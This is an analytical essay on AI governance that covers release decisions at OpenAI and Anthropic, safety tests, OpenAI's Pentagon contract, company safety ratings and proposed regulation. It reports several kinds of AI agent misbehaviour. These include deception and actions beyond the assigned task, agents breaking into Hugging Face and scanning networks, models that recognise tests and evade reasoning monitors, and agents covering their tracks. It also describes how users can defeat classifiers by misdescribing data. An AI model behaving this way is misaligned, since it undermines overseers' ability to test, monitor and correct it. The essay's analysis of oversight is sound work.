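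Shelving a model keeps it away from customers but doesn't by itself stop staff from using it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it confirmed the cancellation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI thinks companies should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it regards a full safety case as a long-term goal and was still writing its framework for this. Such a requirement would put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts does.

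That August, a dispute arose over who would assess the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), its work went to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity, and OpenAI called this streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain.

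The two accounts describe much the same arrangement, so the disagreement is largely about whether to call it a team. Specialists who work alongside the engineers may learn of problems sooner. Constantin objects that no single team now sees all of a model's risks, which could matter for a model that is fairly good at both hacking and hiding what it does. Both abilities might fall below the thresholds, but the combination could be dangerous. Jain could recognize the combination if her staff report both findings to her. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI could still hold back a model after the reorganization. But the known reasons were deception and unauthorized actions, so the decision is weak evidence of how well the new arrangement handles biological risks.

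### Anthropic's pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays, which some news reports conflated. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It had limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. It had also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

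*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls a six-week training delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up half of it. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

The release pause makes better classifiers valuable to the whole company. Normally a classifier team competes for staff with the teams that build new products, but while a release is waiting for the classifier, improving it is also the quickest way to get the product to customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Similarly, Amodei prefers pauses to limits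 on computing power because a pause rewards companies for making their technology safer. Once the classifier is good enough, the company can release its product without abandoning the rule that required the pause.

However, Anthropic sets the standard, runs the tests and decides when to resume. A strict standard is easier to keep if the delay costs little, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought that careful development would protect the company's future sales. One morning's trading is weak evidence for this, though, especially after a weekend of rumors that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption.

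In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes another incentive, which he calls the Race to the Top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, but other companies' hiring records could show whether they lose candidates for this reason. If a rival tied its releases to the quality of its classifiers within the next year, that would also support his account.

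### Tests, rules and incentives compared

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Anthropic's new models, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Good scores and pleased users, but uneasy expert testers | Deception and actions beyond the task | Misuse classifiers below standard |
| Rule | No test or threshold for flattery | Company's own bar for alignment | Company's own standard for classifiers |
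| Commercial position | Update to a popular product | Three new models launched that month | Newly listed, with close rivals |
| Decision | Released, then withdrawn within days | Shelved | Paused until classifiers improve |

The most obvious difference is in the tests. OpenAI released the model that scored well, and the two companies held back models when the results were poor. But good tests are not always enough. Boeing's 2012 simulator test of MCAS also gave a clearly bad result, and Boeing went ahead without telling the FAA.

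OpenAI had strong reasons to act in September 2026. Its agents had broken into another company two months earlier, and it had already paused some training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It also gave up less than it might seem, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that month, so customers could buy something new. An improved GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. With the GPT-4o update, OpenAI would also have lost little by waiting, since the old version was still working well, so greed alone doesn't explain that case very well. Commercial incentives probably did more damage earlier, when OpenAI made users' approval part of both the training and the test.

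OpenAI had also changed its rules. It decided after GPT-4o that bad behavior could block a launch, and by November 2026 it had tightened its requirements enough to slow its releases, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Better tests, stricter rules and different incentives all came between the first decision and the others, so the three cases can't show which mattered most. A more informative case would be a model that fails its tests just after a rival has taken the lead, with no recent scandal pushing the company toward caution.

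The public also hears mostly about decisions to hold back a model, because companies get credit for announcing them. A company has little reason to announce that it released a model despite a failed test. Companies could correct this by publishing every standard that a released model failed to meet and the reason for the exception.

### Models that recognize a test

Even a company that always acts on its test results can make the wrong release decision if a model behaves differently during testing. GPT-6.2 Astra's system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, records more signs than before that the model detected it was in a test. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. On most alignment tests, it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra.

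Similar scores may hide a change for the worse. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test and normally otherwise, then

measured rate of misbehavior = true rate × share of tests it doesn't recognize.

Suppose two models each misbehave in 3 percent of tests, and each behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. If the older model recognizes 20 percent of the tests, its true rate of misbehavior is 3.75 percent. If the newer one recognizes 40 percent, its true rate is 5 percent, a third higher despite the same score. These figures are too high if the models sometimes recognize a test and carry on as usual.

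Researchers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test by making it less aware that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognizing a test, suppressed them, and saw some kinds of misbehavior become more common. Rost argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) that even full access to a model's parameters and training records doesn't solve the problem. That is true so far, but Anthropic's experiment suggests such access can reduce it. Developers can also compare test results with what their monitors find in ordinary use. If a model misbehaves in 1 percent of tests and 4 percent of similar real tasks, the tests are too easy to recognize or too unlike the real work.

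The problem is hardest for the models rated most dangerous in companies' frameworks. OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control covers models so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control." A model in this tier could presumably also hide the abilities that put it there. A company would therefore have to stop at an earlier tier, where its tests still work, but OpenAI describes most of its tiers for this risk as exploratory.

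### When scores improve and safety doesn't

A score can also become misleading without the model's awareness. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI testing and safety and see a common pattern, in which scores improve while the quality they are meant to measure remains uncertain. One study they cite looked at 60 widely used tests and found that 29 could hardly separate the best models because their scores were so close. Another reviewed 445 articles about such tests and found that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

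The uncertainty can be large enough to change a release decision. Suppose a company will release a model only if it shows no serious misbehavior in 200 test tasks. A model that seriously misbehaves on 1 percent of such tasks has about a 13 percent chance of passing (0.99^200). If the company retrains the model after each failure but the rate stays at 1 percent, it has about a 51 percent chance of getting at least one pass in five tries.

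Retraining usually changes a model, often for the better, so a company that holds back one version and releases a later one may well have fixed the problem. To check, it could keep some tests secret from the retraining team and use them only once, on the version it intends to release. It could also report how many versions it tried. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly suggest that testers fix the number of attack attempts in advance, because almost any safeguard looks better if nobody tries very hard to break it. They also suggest reporting a model's abilities, its behavior and its developer's openness separately, instead of combining them into one safety score.

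Their survey doesn't estimate how far scores have diverged from safety, because the studies differ too much to combine. A test can still be valid when models' scores are close together. If every leading model refuses 99 percent of a set of dangerous requests, the test no longer distinguishes between them, but that may be because they have all become safer on those requests.

### Government institutes

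An outside body with no product to sell could run secret tests. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models, often before release, and gives away the software it uses. But companies take part voluntarily, and the institute can't block a release. The United States has a similar arrangement. According to Johnson, Amodei has suggested that Congress could empower a federal center to decide when a pause in AI development is warranted, so he evidently doesn't think it has that power now.

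The European Union is a partial exception. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk, and to fine a company that refuses. These powers are too new to have much of a record.

Rost compares six systems for overseeing AI and rates the accountability of the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices as strong. The agency reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, and it can later recall the device or withdraw its approval. But most of these devices perform narrow tasks and stay the same after approval, so reviewers can still judge how well they work. Rost points out that the most capable models in his comparison are overseen by some of the weakest institutions, which makes it impossible to tell whether oversight suffers because the models are hard to test or because nobody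 has the authority to stop them. The ratings are his own, and he recommends that others repeat them.

Testing without authority is still useful when a problem is easy to fix. In 2025 the American center found two security flaws in ChatGPT's agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day of being told. OpenAI wanted to know about the flaws and lost almost nothing by fixing them. If the center had concluded that the agent needed another three months of work, it could only have advised OpenAI to wait.

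## Technical safeguards and contract terms in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

When a government buys access to an AI model, the company may want to limit what officials do with it. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It argued that technical safeguards would enforce its limits better than a usage policy alone. A usage policy is a company's written list of what customers may not do with its product.

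### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's Claude was already running on classified networks through the software company Palantir. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts within 180 days, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026). He later gave Anthropic until February 27 to drop its limits.

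By the last day, the main obstacle was commercial data, such as the phone locations and browsing histories that brokers sell. US law lets government agencies buy this data, and AI makes it practical to analyze the records of millions of people. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* gives the example of searching a huge database of messages to assign every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. Anthropic wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude on commercial data in bulk. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* reports that the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's wording would have stopped employees from even searching LinkedIn.

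The talks failed. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk," a label that shuts it out of military contracts. A few hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement.

### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI relies on four protections: it controls its own "safety stack" (the classifiers and other software around the model), the models run only in the cloud, employees with security clearances work alongside the military, and the contract restricts some uses. OpenAI wrote that other companies had weakened their technical guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on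 usage policies.

A company can't enforce its usage policy against violations it never discovers. An American airstrike killed 120 children at an Iranian school on the first day of the Iran war. When a reporter asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike, he said he didn't know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Using Claude to suggest targets wouldn't have broken either of Anthropic's limits if people made the final decisions. But his answer suggests that a supplier may learn little about how the military uses its model. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, thinks software might achieve what a contract can't, because it can stop a prohibited use as it happens.

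### What a classifier could recognize

A classifier can judge a request for nerve gas instructions mostly by its text, because the instructions are dangerous whoever asks for them. But a request to summarize someone's social media posts could have the same text whether it came from an officer checking a job applicant or a program profiling a whole city. An unnamed source familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations raised this objection in *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance* (Field, 2026), and added that a classifier can't confirm whether a person reviewed a decision to attack.

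Whether such requests amount to mass surveillance depends on their scale, their purpose and the legal authority behind them. Software can measure scale, but only if it combines many requests. Suppose, hypothetically, that 500 analysts each ask about 20 people a day for ordinary reasons, for a total of 10,000 requests. A program to profile a million Americans in 100 days would add 10,000 more a day. A classifier that checks each request separately would miss this, but a count across all accounts would show that requests had doubled.

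Understanding AI points out that the government would naturally divide such work among many copies of a model, none of which would have enough context to recognize the program. This is a strong objection to relying on the model to refuse, but a weaker one to monitoring all the copies together, which OpenAI could do if it can store and compare classified requests. OpenAI says its setup will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits, but its public account doesn't mention comparing requests across users.

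Even a perfect count wouldn't reveal the purpose of the extra requests. They might be background checks for security clearances, which also involve many Americans. Officials could also replace names with code numbers or describe the data as foreign. In a leaked memo summarized in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, Amodei similarly argued that a model can't tell where its data came from and that users can often defeat a refusal by misdescribing the data. He called such safeguards in military use "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater." The percentages are a competitor's guess, and Amodei later apologized for the memo, according to Fortune (2026).

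Legal authority is even harder to judge from a request. In 2013 the public learned that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting the phone records of millions of Americans under a court order. A classifier that checked only for a valid court order would have approved the program.

A classifier could still block blunt requests, such as one for a list of everyone in a town who has criticized the president. An official would then have to disguise what he was doing, which might discourage some abuses. But Anthropic counted on being able to investigate and ban people who repeatedly attack its classifiers. OpenAI can't easily ban the Pentagon, which gives a determined official an advantage over an ordinary attacker.

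### Whether OpenAI may block a lawful request

Under the contract, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes," while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack. Tillipman asks which provision takes precedence if the safety stack blocks a lawful use, and the published clauses don't settle this. Field's source said OpenAI couldn't block an action the government considers legal. OpenAI replies that it controls the safeguards and won't deploy its models without them.

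In his January memo, Hegseth also told the department to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military uses, and a classifier could easily count as such a policy. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract document that called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates." A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the Pentagon agreed to remove the wording. If so, the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, and OpenAI was able to resist at least once.

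OpenAI may not always be able to keep its classifiers strict, because its freedom to do so depends partly on staying ahead of its competitors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped that having the best models would persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them." He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

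### Cloud servers and cleared staff

Cloud-only deployment works without anyone having to interpret a request. A drone that loses its connection can't use a model on a distant server, and OpenAI can update its classifiers without access to thousands of devices. But a model in the cloud could still choose a target and plan the attack before a weapon carried out the last step on its own. The restriction also does little to prevent mass surveillance, which requires so much data that an agency would almost certainly run it in the cloud anyway.

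For now, the Pentagon also gives up little by accepting the restriction. Understanding AI argues that the most capable models need too much computing power to fit inside a drone and are poorly suited to real-time targeting. The restriction would matter more if companies developed smaller models that were good at such targeting.

OpenAI's cleared employees could supply some of the context that a classifier lacks. An engineer working with a military unit may know whether a jump in requests came from background checks. But the Pentagon has about 2.8 million service members and civilian employees, so OpenAI's staff can observe only a small part of what it does. The February 27 contract amendment that The Intercept obtained assigns OpenAI's engineers to help government employees set up and use the system, including in combat commands. Because their job is to make the system useful, these engineers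 may be slow to question how the military uses it.

OpenAI employees who suspect the Pentagon is misusing the technology may also have no effective way to report it. An engineer who exposed a classified program could lose her career and face legal trouble. Employees could presumably warn OpenAI's executives, but the public doesn't know whether the executives could then suspend that use. Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions," and said that Hegseth had the final authority over how the Pentagon used the technology.

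The amendment's "System Oversight" section might answer this, but the government blacked out all of it. The Google and xAI documents that The Intercept received have no such section. The government had not yet released the equivalent contracts for those companies' classified work, so this difference doesn't prove that OpenAI got better terms.

### Laws that can change

The contract clauses OpenAI published mostly refer to existing law and Pentagon policy. For example, the Pentagon may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Amodei objected that Hegseth could change that policy by himself. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today," so later changes wouldn't loosen its limits.

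The published wording only partly supports this reply. It gives the date of a 2023 directive on testing autonomous weapons, but not of the policies on human control or intelligence work. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that nothing OpenAI had released would keep the Pentagon from changing its policies (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*). Unpublished clauses might prevent such changes.

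Even if the contract locked in current law, officials could still change how they interpret it. The main surveillance laws cited in the contract already existed when the NSA was collecting phone records. The original contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information," which left open whether data that anyone can buy is private. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told Congress that it bought phone location data in bulk and didn't think it needed a warrant, according to Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, first said the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyze such data on a large scale. She later conceded that OpenAI couldn't stop an agency from buying it, but maintained that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance.

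OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. By then the prohibited use would already have happened, and ending the contract would also withdraw OpenAI's technology from every legitimate use. Tillipman also cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend so heavily on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep access if Anthropic tried to withdraw it. OpenAI could find it just as hard to leave once the military relied on its models.

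### The March amendment

On March 2, after several days of criticism, OpenAI published new wording for the agreement. The Pentagon agreed that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals." A second clause applies this ban to deliberate tracking or monitoring with commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, wouldn't use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the change but hadn't signed it.

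This was an improvement because it addressed the commercial data over which Anthropic's talks had broken down. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for dispute. If an analyst studies a foreign group and the model also produces profiles of Americans who contacted the group, the Pentagon could call the profiles incidental. The published clauses also don't define "surveillance." Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who co-founded a political group that receives money from Anthropic, doubted that the Pentagon would apply the word to compiling dossiers on citizens from databases, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026).

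The missing definition also affects the classifiers, because OpenAI would need a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of surveillance, like the "constitution" behind Anthropic's classifiers. If OpenAI and the Pentagon disagreed about what belonged on the list, a more accurate classifier would only enforce one side's view more consistently.

Public pressure helped bring about the amendment. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. But critics could object only to clauses they had read, and two days after the amendment, OpenAI's US national security policy lead said that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated" and that the companies and officials involved had three months to work out the details. OpenAI had therefore said it was confident in its safeguards before settling how they would work.

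### Where the agreement stands

On August 31 the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work, as described in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). That arrangement is separate from OpenAI's signed agreement with the Pentagon. In September OpenAI repeated that the signed agreement prohibits all three uses, but its full text remains secret.

Anthropic challenged its exclusion as a supply chain risk in two courts, under different laws. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). One judge dissented, and Anthropic was considering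 its next step (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Other suppliers can see that they may lose the Pentagon's business if they refuse its terms, which gives OpenAI a reason to avoid blocking a use that the Pentagon insists is lawful.

Nobody outside the classified system can tell whether OpenAI's safeguards work. The public doesn't know how many requests the classifiers have blocked, how many of those were harmless, or whether a cleared employee has ever objected to anything. The lack of known abuse is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because both a surveillance program and a successful block would be secret. The case therefore can't show whether technical safeguards protect better than a usage policy, or whether the contract Anthropic wanted would have restrained the Pentagon better. OpenAI's technical safeguards still depend on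 contract terms, which determine what its classifiers may block and what its staff may do about a violation.

An inspector with a security clearance could learn much more by planting fake surveillance requests, just as a company could test its own reviewers with fake dangerous sessions. The inspector would have to spread the requests across several military accounts to see whether OpenAI notices a pattern that isn't visible in any single request.

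## Company ratings, staff accounts and proposals for institutional change

Few outsiders will be able to plant fake requests inside an AI company or a classified network. Most have to judge a company by what it publishes or what its staff tell them. This evidence is weaker than an experiment, but it covers many more companies than the OpenAI and Anthropic cases do, and reformers rely on it when they argue for new institutions.

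### Two ratings of the same companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered public documents and survey answers up to June 3. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and each decided how to weight the indicators. No company averaged above a C+.

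In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI looked only at safety frameworks. They scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Vague wording like "may consider" lowered a company's score. The median score was 18 percent. Five companies appear in both ratings.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall (maximum 4.3) | Future of Life Institute, governance | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Stelling and colleagues, governance |
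|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | 20% | 11% |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 21% | 15% |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 16% | 16% |

Both ratings place Anthropic and OpenAI highest but differ on governance at the other three companies. xAI fails in one rating and scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind and Meta in the other. Stelling and colleagues gave credit only for what a framework commits a company to do, while the institute's panel also considered factors such as how a company treats whistleblowers.

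Neither group is entirely detached from what it rates. The institute organized a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that it then ranked third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

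### Technical work and governance

Although the companies are full of engineers, they were rated about as poorly on testing models as on governing themselves. Converted to numbers on the index's scale, the nine companies' grades average 0.99 for risk assessment and 0.97 for governance, both roughly a D. In the other rating, the median is 20 percent for governance and 21 percent for risk treatment, which covers safeguards and monitoring. These comparisons are rough, because a C in governance may be easier to earn than a C in testing.

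Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 75 percent on governance if it copied the best provision any of the 12 companies had adopted for each criterion. It would score only 28 percent on risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable and what measurements would reveal it. Good governance provisions therefore exist but most companies haven't adopted them, whereas nobody has published a good way to do the risk analysis.

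Companies could fix several gaps in their AI safety frameworks without any new research. Only Anthropic's framework creates a dedicated executive post for managing AI risks, and only Microsoft's explicitly makes designated senior executives responsible for them. Seven of the 12 frameworks score zero on internal audit, and none commits the company to letting outside testers publish their findings without interference.

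### The limits of published documents

OpenAI led the index in risk assessment because of its broad range of tests and its use of outside testers. By June 3, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, an internal OpenAI team had already noticed the agents' unauthorized message board, but the company had published nothing about it. The panel rightly advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before using models broadly inside the company, rather than afterward. The Hugging Face breach arose from internal testing a month later.

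A rating based on company documents can be too low if the company takes precautions it never describes, or too high if it breaks promises it has published. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety report. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. If ratings begin to affect sales or legislation, companies will have a reason to improve their documents first, since that costs less than improving their practices.

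Researchers could test the ratings by checking whether highly rated companies later have fewer serious incidents. But they would need comparable incident records from every company, which no one publishes.

### What staff say stops them

Interviews can show what happens between a bad test result and a decision. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 practitioners who evaluated products built on language models in early 2025, at organizations from startups to Fortune 500 companies. The gap is between having test results and being able to act on them. The difficulties were similar in very different organizations, so the paper suggests that they come from the current state of the technology. When a team does nothing about a bad result, the reason may therefore be that nobody knows how to fix the model, rather than that managers are in the way. The sample probably leaves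 out teams that have given up on formal testing.

*Organization Matters* (2025) focuses more on management. It draws on the experience of red teamers, who attack a system to find its flaws, and reports that their effectiveness depends on resources, how managers divide the work, and competing priorities. It also notes that companies have a strong reason not to disclose what red teamers find, since disclosure could hurt the companies' reputations.

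Such complaints are older than ChatGPT. In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners, many of whom described a lack of accountability and misaligned incentives in organizations that reacted mainly to outside pressure. The technology has changed since then, but the incentives the study describes resemble those in the OpenAI and Boeing cases.

None of these studies focuses on the people who test the most capable models before release, and frustrated employees may be more willing than others to give an interview. The index's company survey has 16 questions about whistleblowing, but companies answer them rather than individual staff. Researchers could anonymously survey safety staff at every leading developer about the last serious problem they found and what happened next. With 200 randomly chosen respondents, they could estimate the share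 of warnings that managers ignored, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points, if most of the people asked took part.

### Independent investigation of incidents

METR, one of the two groups that examined the agents' records after the Hugging Face breach, wants AI companies to log every incident in which an agent seriously misbehaves and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review these investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers could run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes covering their tracks.

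Under a voluntary system, the company still decides whom to invite and what they may see. OpenAI, for example, limited METR and Redwood Research to one week of events. METR's questions, such as which training runs taught an agent to misbehave, are also mainly about the models. The answers might explain why an agent scanned OpenAI's network but not why the people who saw the scan did nothing. To explain that, investigators would have to make as much use of their access to staff as of their access to data.

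Aviation provides some evidence for independent investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a crash, and it identified the ambiguity in early terrain warnings. But the board can only recommend fixes, so someone else has to require them, and the FAA refused to require clearer warnings.

The number of incidents is another obstacle. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly looking into tens of thousands by late September. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. If 100 out of 10,000 incidents each deserved a two-month investigation, a single team would need almost 17 years. Software will therefore have to do much of the sorting, and investigators may never see a serious incident that it misclassifies.

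August, who audits AI systems, would also require companies to report incidents within a fixed legal deadline. She describes a university chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions but began opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed it but kept no official record of the incident, because no rule required it. She says that most organizations she audits have no such records.

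### A standards body on the model of finance

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for testing advanced models. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees stockbrokers. By September, leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

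Hassabis is probably the most prominent defender of giving industry a large role in regulating itself. He argues that rapid progress calls for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous." An industry body could rewrite its tests in weeks and hire people who know the models well. Careful companies would also have a selfish reason to want their rivals tested, since one company's disaster could lead to harsh rules for all of them.

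FINRA is called a self-regulator, but stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, it can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. Discipline in the industry is still uneven. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Egan and colleagues found that about half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year.

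An AI body would have a harder time disciplining its members than FINRA, which oversees thousands of firms and can easily expel one. Only about five companies build the most capable models, and if one left, the body would lose much of its funding and its claim to speak for the industry. The companies' record on voluntary promises isn't encouraging either. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

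Rubio-Licht also quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." She wants companies to be required to fix what testers find, and warns that evaluations could otherwise become a "checkbox exercise." New York City's hiring audits show this danger is real. A standards body would probably do the most good if a government agency required companies to join and enforced the body's decisions.

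### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward by December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in who tests the models and how much a company must prove.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Conditions for release |
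|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff | Independent verification organizations | Government must approve each advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

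Government evaluators inside a company could see failed tests that never appear in a published report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that British and American government testers have found problems that developers fixed before release. But the companies had volunteered for those tests, and evaluators with the power to delay a product may meet more resistance. Evaluators could also grow too close to the people they work with every day. US nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants and limit how long each inspector stays, and an AI regulator could do the same.

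Independent verification organizations would be easier to expand. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, favors a "competitive market of independent verifiers" because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. But if companies choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers may compete by being lenient, as pollution auditors did in Gujarat. The White House has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, which gets auditors into companies quickly but lets each company pick its own. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund would cost little, and the evidence for doing so is stronger than for almost any other proposal in this debate.

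Release approval gives the decision to someone who doesn't profit from the product. The government has shown that it can act quickly. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order the company to suspend it. But approval depends on the quality of the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar proposal, says that such a requirement binds "in proportion to" the capacity of the agency that runs the tests. Government testers would also face models that recognize when they are being tested.

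Liability depends less on testing in advance. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which seems to fit the Hugging Face breach. A developer that expects to pay for such damage has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator has thought of the danger. But liability also discourages developers from disclosing incidents. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it because OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and said so. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring companies to report incidents and increasing the damages for those that hide them. Liability would also deter too little where the harm could exceed everything a company owns.

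### Industry influence

Companies can weaken a law before it passes as well as afterward. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticizes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

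OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act in September. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the version introduced in July would have overridden new state laws on matters such as auditing and incident reporting. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws alone. A careful company may support a bill because it wants its rivals to follow the same rules, so a company's support doesn't prove that a bill is weak. OpenAI's motives would be clearer if we knew whether it supports the revised version as actively.

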